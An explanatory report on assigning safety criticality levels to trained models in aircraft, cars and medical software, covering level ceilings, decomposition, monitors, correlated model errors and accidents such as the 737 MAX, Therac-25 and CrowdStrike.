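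Unlike a checklist of development tasks, this shows the effect of having little data. It also makes testing manageable for functions that act only on demand. If a model is allotted half the maximum probability of dangerous failure for its SIL, its developers need about 60 independent trials without a dangerous error at SIL 1, and about 60,000 at SIL 4. For functions that work continuously, Braband and Schäbe cite a requirement of 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours at SIL 4, and say that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

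The calculation assumes that readings from full tanks follow a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason and admit that even this simple case requires complicated mathematics. A camera model with millions of weights has no such formula. Braband and Schäbe recommend restricting critical systems to types of model that an assessor can analyse, which would exclude many of the networks that perform best on images.

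A more serious objection is that the model's errors may be systematic, as when the person detector misses people in unusual postures. Steam from a nearby vent might make one tank look half empty every time, and an average over all tanks would hide this. The allowance therefore works only if the trials resemble the real demands in type and proportion, and somebody has searched for conditions in which the model fails repeatedly. That search is a large part of learning assurance, so the two approaches are better used together.

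### Should there be a ceiling?

EASA and the standards committee have a good case for stopping at Level C. The traditional objectives lose much of their value for a neural network, the replacements are new, and testing cannot make up for these weaknesses at the highest levels. A regulator that approved a Level A model today would be relying on a process with no record of producing safe models.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or trace, are unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude most neural networks even at Level D, including the altitude function, whose advice a pilot can ignore.

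However, a ceiling is based on the accidents a model could cause, not those it could prevent. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA states that AI cannot lower safety expectations, but acknowledges that some applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods could not achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, give detecting obstacles, seeing in poor visibility and finding casualties as examples. Their employers would gain from easier approval, but the examples are reasonable. A helicopter crew searching a valley in cloud may have no conventional system that can recognise a cable.

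The ceiling allows some of these uses. If a cable detector only adds a warning to what the crew already do, missing a cable leaves them about as safe as they were without it, and the function may well qualify for Level C or D. If the crew trust the detector enough to fly somewhere they would otherwise have avoided, the level rises and the ceiling excludes the model. The model is most useful in that situation, but the crew also depend on it most, which is a good reason to demand more evidence.

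On a large airliner, a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs Level A. EUROCAE points out that in many light aircraft the same failure condition may need only Level C. So in principle a trained model could perform a function whose failure would kill everyone in a small aircraft, but not the same function in an airliner. This follows from a long-standing policy of demanding less from small aircraft. It may give regulators useful experience, but at a higher risk to the people on board.

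EASA intends to revisit its limit as experience grows. In June it announced a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which includes a one-level reduction. The announcement does not mention the limit, so it is unclear whether a Level B function could qualify through that reduction.

Experience could plausibly justify raising the ceiling to Level B. A large fleet might collect enough failure-free hours in a decade if the model and its operating conditions stayed much the same, though few developers would leave a model unchanged for that long. No fleet will fly enough hours to justify Level A, so developers would need a mathematical proof that the model cannot make certain dangerous errors, or an aircraft design in which its errors cannot cause a catastrophe.

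## Lowering a component's level by separating or monitoring it

Trained models in dangerous machines often have a low criticality level because engineers have made another part responsible for safety. On the infusion pump, that part was the flow restrictor. A small conventional program can sometimes do the same job. In aviation, this arrangement can allow a Level C model to take part in a function that needs Level A, despite the ceiling on learned items.

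Lowering the model's level is safe only if the model and the component that guards against its errors cannot fail from the same cause. That component must also be able to detect danger and have a safe state to put the machine into, and it must meet the full criticality level that the model no longer has to meet.

### How the standards split a level

Aircraft engineers list the parts that would have to go wrong together to cause a given failure condition, and they call this group a functional failure set. Suppose a conventional monitor compares the runway model's output with the aircraft's satellite position and cancels the landing if the two disagree. The aircraft lands on the grass only if the model gives a false position and the monitor fails to detect it, so the set has two members.

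*Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presented the rules for such sets at an FAA conference while an SAE committee was still drafting them. For a catastrophic condition, the developer must put one member at Level A or two independent members at Level B, and no other member may be below Level C. For a hazardous condition, the developer must put one member at Level B or two independent members at Level C, and no other member may be below Level D. No member may have a lower level than its own failure would require. Since EASA accepts no learned item above Level C, the runway model needs one conventional partner at Level A or two at Level B.

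Beland, an engineer at Boeing, joked about "DALgebra", in which A equals B times B, and B equals C times C, so four Cs seem to make an A. The draft ruled this out. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) likewise states that a developer can take credit for the architecture only once. Beland also warned that two Level B parts do not easily make a Level A function, because the team still has to develop and integrate the whole function at Level A.

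Carmakers can lower a component's level through ASIL decomposition. A component normally inherits the highest ASIL of the requirements it serves, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that its level can drop if a second, sufficiently independent component also satisfies the requirement. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker split ASIL D into B(D) and B(D), or into D(D) and QM(D). The letter in brackets records the original level, because the carmaker still has to integrate and review the pair at ASIL D.

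According to *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), when a safety requirement is split between two components, each must be able to meet it by itself. Suppose a steering assistant must never push harder than the driver can resist. A torque limiter can guarantee this whatever the lane model does, so the limiter gets D(D) and the model gets QM(D). Alternatively, the assistant might steer only when the camera model and a map-based detector agree. Either could then prevent a wrong movement, so each could be B(D).

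Under IEC 62304, each item of medical software inherits the class of the whole software system unless the manufacturer explains how it has segregated the item from the others, for example by running it on its own processor. On the infusion pump, a limiter program on a separate processor could block any rate above 2 millilitres an hour. The limiter would be Class C, because a software safeguard is classed by the harm it prevents. The dosing model could drop to Class B, as it could with the flow restrictor. The whole software system would stay in Class C, because only safeguards outside it can lower its class.

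| Scheme | Level of the whole | Permitted splits | Lowest level for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A | One part at A or two at B; the others at C or above | C |
| Cars | D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D) or B(D) + B(D) | QM(D) |
| Medical software | C | Each segregated item by the harm it could still cause | A |

Carmakers therefore have the most to gain. The same lane model could require ASIL D work or no ISO 26262 work of its own, depending on the other components used with it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies only ASIL decomposition as a method for lowering a learned component's level once the hazard analysis is complete.

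### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose two channels each fail in one demand out of 100. If they fail independently, both fail in one demand out of 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. If *p* is the failure probability of one channel and *β* is the shared fraction, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

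Both channels now fail together about once in 925 demands. On the IEC 61508 scale, the pair drops from the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 to SIL 2, although each channel is as reliable as before.

A third channel with the same weakness would improve the result only to about once in 1,000, because the shared failures remain. Cutting the shared fraction from 10 to 5 per cent instead would improve it to about once in 1,700. For hardware, engineers usually estimate this fraction from a checklist covering items such as separate cables and power supplies. No such checklist is established for trained models. Two person detectors that were both trained on pictures of upright people might share nearly all their failures when a worker crouches.

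For this reason, aviation regulators are wary of claims of independence. A joint team from Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States met from 2022 to 2025 to agree on how to treat development errors that affect several parts at once. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* gives the example of two controllers whose software was built with different compilers. This protects against a mistake in one compiler, but not against a mistake in the requirements that both programs follow. The regulators expect the manufacturer to list which sources of error its design protects against and which it does not. They do not want development errors to be assigned a probability, and they describe the assessment as inherently subjective.

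### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independence in software, from 1986, examined N-version programming, the practice of taking a vote among separately written programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

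The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and found no fault in the specification. Shared mistakes appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time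 programmer in the group made several of them.

The experiment covered only one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be much less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence predicts, but not that it is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and found that minor differences in how people develop the programs would probably do little to prevent shared failures. Two teams of good engineers can therefore satisfy an assessor that they worked separately and still produce programs that fail together.

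### Do trained models make the same mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry tests. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

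Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. Most of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times. The worst group still failed 419 times, apparently because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the group's members share.

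Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve models were given 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

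Those experiments tested programs written by models, but models also agree on wrong answers when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

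*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, whereas two models guessing among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

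Shared errors matter especially for a machine that stops when two models disagree, because it keeps running when both make the same mistake. None of these experiments tested detectors that use different sensors, and a camera and a laser scanner probably share fewer errors than two language models do. Even so, a manufacturer that wants to lower a model's level by adding a second model should measure how often both fail on the same scenes.

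### When a simple monitor works

An independent monitor only needs to detect when the model's output would be dangerous, not do the model's job. Fenn and colleagues describe runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex function and switches to a trusted alternative if the function's inputs or outputs become unsafe. If the whole function needs Level A, the monitor and the alternative get Level A, and the complex function can get Level C.

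This works best when engineers can define danger with a few reliable measurements. On the driverless army truck, for example, a laser scanner wired to the brakes should trigger them when an object is closer than the stopping distance, vt + v²/2a, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 3 metres at 10 km/h and 26 metres at 40 km/h. The program that checks this is short enough for engineers to review line by line and test thoroughly, so it can be given the full rating.

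Aviation has a working example of such a monitor, a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to fly into the ground. Fenn and colleagues find this system compelling evidence for runtime assurance. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain, which conventional software can do well. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a more modest arrangement for a learned vision function, in which the model does not directly control the aircraft and conventional subsystems limit and monitor its output.

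A monitor's simplicity can lead to false alarms. The truck's scanner cannot tell tall grass from a person, so it has to stop for both. If a monitor on the excavator checked ten images a second and wrongly raised an alarm on one in 10,000, the machine would stop about every 17 minutes. The site manager would soon want to switch the monitor off, and without it the model's low level would no longer be justified.

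The monitor also needs reliable inputs. If it uses the same camera as the model, a dirty lens can leave both without a usable image. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the monitor reuses the model's image-processing code, that code would need the monitor's level, because an error in it could disable the monitor just when the model goes wrong.

### When stopping is not safe

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* argues that automated vehicles have to keep working after a fault, so they don't fit ISO 26262's tacit assumption that switching off a faulty function leaves the car in a safe state. Stopping an excavator usually leaves everyone safer, but switching off a car's steering on a motorway bend is dangerous.

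Whether a system can safely be switched off depends on what happens afterwards. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which ran two different programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. This was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing safely without the system.

On the landing aircraft, the monitor keeps a false runway position from reaching the controls by removing the guidance. Losing guidance just above the ground in fog may also be a hazardous failure condition. If it is, the model's failure alone would cause it, so the functional failure set has one member and the model needs Level B, a level EASA does not allow for it. The manufacturer would then have to add a backup that can guide the aircraft through the rest of the landing or a safe climb away.

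The backup then needs a high level too, and it must perform adequately for as long as the monitor keeps the model switched off. A backup that could do the whole job at Level A might make the model unnecessary, unless the model has another benefit, such as using fewer resources. Fenn and colleagues discuss a drone collision-avoidance system that saves memory and power by using neural networks for most situations and a lookup table for those in which the networks perform badly. Each network is solely responsible for its share of the situations, so the design does not lower its level.

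### When no simple check exists

A monitor for a perception model often has to solve the same problem as the model. To report that the excavator's detector has missed a crouching worker, the monitor must find the worker itself. Developers could give the monitor its own sensors, but critics quoted by Fenn and colleagues expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's, in which case a weaker detector would be checking a stronger one.

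Adjusting the model's output does not solve this. One method adds a mathematically derived margin to the box a detector draws around each object, so that the box contains the whole object. This corrects a badly placed box, but it does not help when the detector misses a person altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

Another approach is to detect when an image is unlike the training images. Fenn and colleagues note that many of these monitors are themselves learned, so assuring them raises the same problem. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues see no sound way to measure how often the advanced versions work, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. They recommend using such monitors as a last line of defence but leaving them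 out of the calculation. By contrast, engineers can estimate how often a satellite-position check will work, such as one that stops a German traffic-sign model from operating in France.

Kläs and colleagues also calculate how much a partly effective monitor raises the miss rate a model is allowed. In their example, a car may overlook at most 2 stop signs in 1,000 without a warning. They reserve 0.5 for driving outside the intended conditions, which leaves about 1.5 for the model. In testing, their monitor flags 85 of about 200 missed signs. At the high confidence they require, this shows only that the monitor catches at least 30 per cent of misses, so the model may miss about 2.1 signs in 1,000. The monitor, like a human supervisor, would have to catch nine misses in ten to justify a reduction of one SIL.

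Testing a monitor also becomes harder as the model improves. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches 99 errors in 100, engineers need about 300 independent model errors, all caught. If the model errs once in 10,000 images, they need about three million images. Planted errors are quicker to produce but may not resemble the model's real mistakes.

Free text is even harder to monitor. Suppose a language model drafts instructions for patients leaving hospital. A conventional program can find each dose and compare it with a table of safe limits. But if the model writes "take these with your usual painkillers" when it should have written "instead of your usual painkillers", every dose may be within its limit and the patient may still take an overdose. A second language model could check the sentence, but it may miss the mistake for the same reason the first one made it. A model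 that serves many functions would also need a different check for each.

Designers can sometimes make a check possible by restricting what the model can produce. The hospital could have the model choose drugs and doses from a fixed form, let a conventional program add up the total for each ingredient, and print approved sentences based on the result. The program could then carry the high rating, provided its list of the patient's existing medicines came from the pharmacy record and not the model.

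## Components that were rated too low

A component can safely have a low criticality level if something else reliably keeps its errors from causing harm. In several well-documented accidents, that safeguard was weaker than the designers believed or did not exist. The designers had counted on a person to catch the component's errors, seen the component as a supporting part, assumed that software would not fail, or treated the component's output as only advice. Some of these components never had a formal rating, and for those the nearest equivalent is how much checking their makers thought they needed.

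### Counting on a person

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and these tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing's remedy included MCAS, a function in the flight control computer that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports that Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard, which implies extra work for the pilots and perhaps injuries, but no deaths.

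The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily notice the movement, could hold the nose up with the control column, and would promptly use their trim switches to turn the stabiliser back, relieving the force on the column. Boeing also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, pilots would follow a memorised procedure to cut off its electric motor. Boeing made the same assumptions, which agreed with FAA guidance, for all its models.

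The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the time allowed for pilots to respond to a failure in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Guidance for test flights typically gives a pilot one second to notice a failure and three more to react. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in those four seconds. The reviewers found no studies to support these times, and pointed out that a test pilot knows which failure is coming.

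Boeing checked pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, the same reading would also shake the captain's control column as a stall warning and trigger airspeed and altitude alerts, so airline pilots would have more problems to deal with than the pilots in the simulator did.

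Boeing also made MCAS much stronger during development. The first version, for high speeds, could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, but the rating stayed at major.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's KNKT gives conflicting accounts of how Boeing reconsidered the rating. It says in one place that pilots tried the larger movement in a simulator and rated it minor, and in another that nobody simulated it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after the version that covered only high speeds. Boeing had reasoned that because high speed was the critical case, adding low speeds changed nothing.

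Boeing rated an MCAS failure during rarer manoeuvres outside normal flight as hazardous, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. But its calculation assumed the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre only a thousandth of the time, which left an allowance of 10⁻⁴ for MCAS itself. That is ten times looser than the limit for a major failure. The reviewers believed the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

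On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors, probably miscalibrated by a repair shop, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Each time the pilots used the trim switches, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. Boeing had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because it assumed the pilots would fully correct each one. Near the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, more than the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short time.

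On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people. That crew did use the cut-off switches, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew and a third pilot in the cockpit. They landed safely, but according to KNKT they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, 55 times the four seconds in the guidance. The House Transportation Committee cited an earlier warning from a simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

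A higher rating would probably have helped. KNKT explains that for a major failure, Boeing did not have to draw a fault tree or work through the effects of each part failing. Both analyses are required for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and they should have shown that one bad sensor could set off MCAS.

The rating also determined whether relying on one sensor appeared acceptable. The Indonesian investigators counted 25 times in 17 years that a 737's stall warning had activated during or soon after take-off. If the fleet averaged 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, that is about one activation per ten million flight hours. This rate would be easily acceptable for a major failure but a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board asked Boeing for the final MCAS fault trees after the crashes. The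 redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors.

The rating could have risen only if someone had doubted the pilots' response, and the official guidance gave Boeing little reason to. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine whether each major hazard that depends mainly on crew action could be catastrophic. This check takes little effort and would work equally well for a trained model whose low criticality level depends on a supervisor.

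Uber relied on a supervisor in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. KPBS (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop.

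Uber had limited the system's emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and expected the operator in the driver's seat to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic brakes, as ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) highlights. Police concluded that the operator was watching a television show.

ISO 26262 is meant for production vehicles, so the test car did not need an ASIL. If the standard had applied, the rating would have depended on the operator, just as the steering assistant's rating depended on the driver. The function would have been rated ASIL B if at least 99 in 100 operators would brake in time, and ASIL D if fewer than 90 in 100 would.

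Streetsblog USA (2019), citing Bloomberg, reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash. This should have prompted a new assessment, because nobody else was in the car to notice if the operator looked away. Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, so it is unclear who would have done the assessment.

A more demanding rating would have helped if it had led Uber to keep an independent brake. For the investigators, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own automatic braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and enabled automatic emergency stops.

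A Florida jury considered a similar reliance on the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance function, ran through a junction at the end of a road, hit a parked car and killed a woman standing beside it. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla blamed the driver, but the jury found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

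The jury evidently did not accept that an instruction to pay attention settled the question of liability. Its verdict did not address the ASIL, however, and the case is less clear because the driver had a foot on the accelerator. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using a newer function, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had broken traffic laws. Among other things, the regulator set out to examine whether drivers had enough time to react.

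### Seeing a component as support

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of an error in a program that ran on the ground. The program, Small Forces, calculated how much each brief thruster firing pushed the spacecraft. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required results in newton-seconds, but the program produced them in pound-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

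Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array. Over nine months the errors added up. The navigators meant the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, and it needed at least 80 to survive, but according to later calculations it passed at about 57.

The board called the software "mission critical" and found that staff had too little training in recognising and treating it that way. It did not report that anyone had formally given the program a low rating, so the low rating was informal, reflected in how people handled the program. The spacecraft's own software for the same calculation used the correct units. The ground version does not appear to have gone through end-to-end testing, and the board could not establish that anyone had independently verified it.

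Under MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon published later, the orbiter's cost alone would make its loss catastrophic. Even the most lenient rating for a ground program whose figures set a spacecraft's course would then be a software criticality index of 2, which calls for in-depth testing. Such testing would very likely have saved the orbiter, because a single test against the specification would have revealed that the figures were wrong by a factor of more than four. NASA (2009) attributes the loss to checks that did not confirm that the navigation software met its requirements.

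CrowdStrike, a computer security company, deliberately treated new versions of its Falcon program differently from the files that told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike tested new versions extensively and let customers delay installing them. The files passed through an automatic validator and then went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike regarded them as configuration data, not code, and wanted to send them quickly because attackers keep changing their methods.

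On 19 July 2024 one of these files made computers crash around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file used a 21st input value but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The validator checked the file as if all 21 values would be supplied, and let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

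CrowdStrike's file could crash a computer just as the program could, so it needed the same rating unless the program reliably rejected bad files. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of values and begun releasing such files in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged release leaves some customers exposed to a new attack for longer, but an hour or two of delay seems a small drawback.

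The distinction between code and data is even less useful for trained models. Replacing the file of weights in the excavator's detector can make it miss crouching workers, even if no code changes. CrowdStrike seems to have recognised this, since it placed its trained models in the category that got extensive testing, along with the program code.

### Assuming that software does not fail

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a much stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target before anything reached the patient. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient got a massive overdose. Earlier machines had independent circuits to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL left much of the job to software.

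AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 used a fault tree. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) lists the assumptions behind it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining ones from the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors are caused by faulty hardware or random interference. The fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, apparently without justification.

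AECL counted random failures but ignored systematic ones. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If the operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, part of the program missed it, and the machine fired with a mix of X-ray and electron settings.

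The older Therac-20 had the same software mistake as the Therac-25, but independent circuits stopped the beam, and users noticed nothing worse than blown fuses.

IEC 62304 now requires a manufacturer to assume that the software fails and then consider what else protects the patient. In the Therac-25, very little else did, so the software would have been in Class C. More rigorous development might have caught the timing error, but a decision by AECL to keep the protective circuits would probably have helped more. AECL eventually fitted an independent shutdown after the accidents.

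A developer who enters a trained model's average error rate in a fault tree as though its errors were random makes a mistake similar to leaving software out of the tree, which few engineers would now do.

### Treating the output as mere advice

Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, also supplied a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gave each patient a score, and each hospital could choose the score that triggered an alert to staff. US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians from medical device rules, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without regulatory review.

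Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged only 33 per cent of the stays in which the patient developed sepsis. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and the patient developed sepsis in about one in eight of those.

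The researchers also found that, 63 per cent of the time, the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random scoring would do so 50 per cent of the time, and Epic's own documents reported 76 to 83 per cent.

Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. Lowering the score that triggers an alert would have caught more cases, but it would also have caused more false alarms and would not have improved the 63 per cent. A weak predictor can still help if staff respond well to it. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022), patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not.

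A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the model partly detected what doctors already suspected. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the study used predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when an alert would have been most useful.

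No one has shown that the model caused a patient's death. But a missed detection can do harm when people take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, as with the helicopter's cable detector. Components that only give advice therefore need a rating based on how staff will actually use them.

A higher safety class under IEC 62304 would have helped little here, because that standard governs how a manufacturer develops software, and the problem was how well the model predicted. Device rules could have helped by requiring evidence from hospitals other than those that supplied the training data. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in guidance that software that raises a sepsis alarm is a medical device. Epic released a revised model that year and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 the FDA authorised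 a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, that its daily blood-pressure estimate made the product an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP had called the estimate a wellness feature, but the FDA said it was not low-risk because a wrong reading could have serious consequences for the user. No accident had prompted the warning, and WHOOP disagreed with it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to accept some blood-pressure estimates as wellness features if companies offer them only for that purpose. The revision did not make the estimates more accurate, so the dispute was really about whether users would rely on them for medical decisions.

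### Was the rating wrong, or the work?

A higher rating usually brings more analysis and testing, but it does not ensure that people follow the rules that already apply to them. In most of these cases, the component was rated too low and people also failed to follow existing rules.

| Case | What a higher rating should have added | Poor work at any rating |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | A fault tree, then a second sensor | Pilots' manuals left out MCAS |
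| Uber test car | Independent automatic braking | No formal safety plan; weak supervision of operators |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | End-to-end testing of the ground program | Programmers did not follow the specification |
| CrowdStrike | Staged release | Program did not check how many values it had |
| Therac-25 | Hardware protection; software errors in the fault tree | AECL dismissed early reports of overdoses |
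| Epic sepsis model | Independent trials before sale | Hospitals adopted it on thin evidence |

MCAS is the clearest case of a wrong rating. Boeing did much of what was required for a hazard rated "major", and the analyses it omitted were not required at that rating. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on the pilots before trying to remove the hazard or add warnings.

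The orbiter's loss is closer to a case of poor work than of a low rating. The specification gave the right units, and the navigators had noticed odd figures by April 1999, within a week of starting to use the program's files. They discussed the figures by email instead of reporting them through the formal system. The board later found that navigation and software validation "received insufficient management oversight" (quoted in Spaceflight Now). Rating the program as critical might have changed little if nobody had enforced the rating.

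The highest rating does not rule out an accident either. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Its flight control computers were among the most critical equipment on board and compared three sensors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its final report, *In-flight Upset, 154 km West of Learmonth* (2011), that the program could not handle one rare pattern of false readings from a single unit. Nobody had foreseen that pattern when writing the requirements. The investigators knew of no other such upset in more than 28 million flight hours. The crew landed the aircraft and everyone survived, so the rating may still have helped a good deal.

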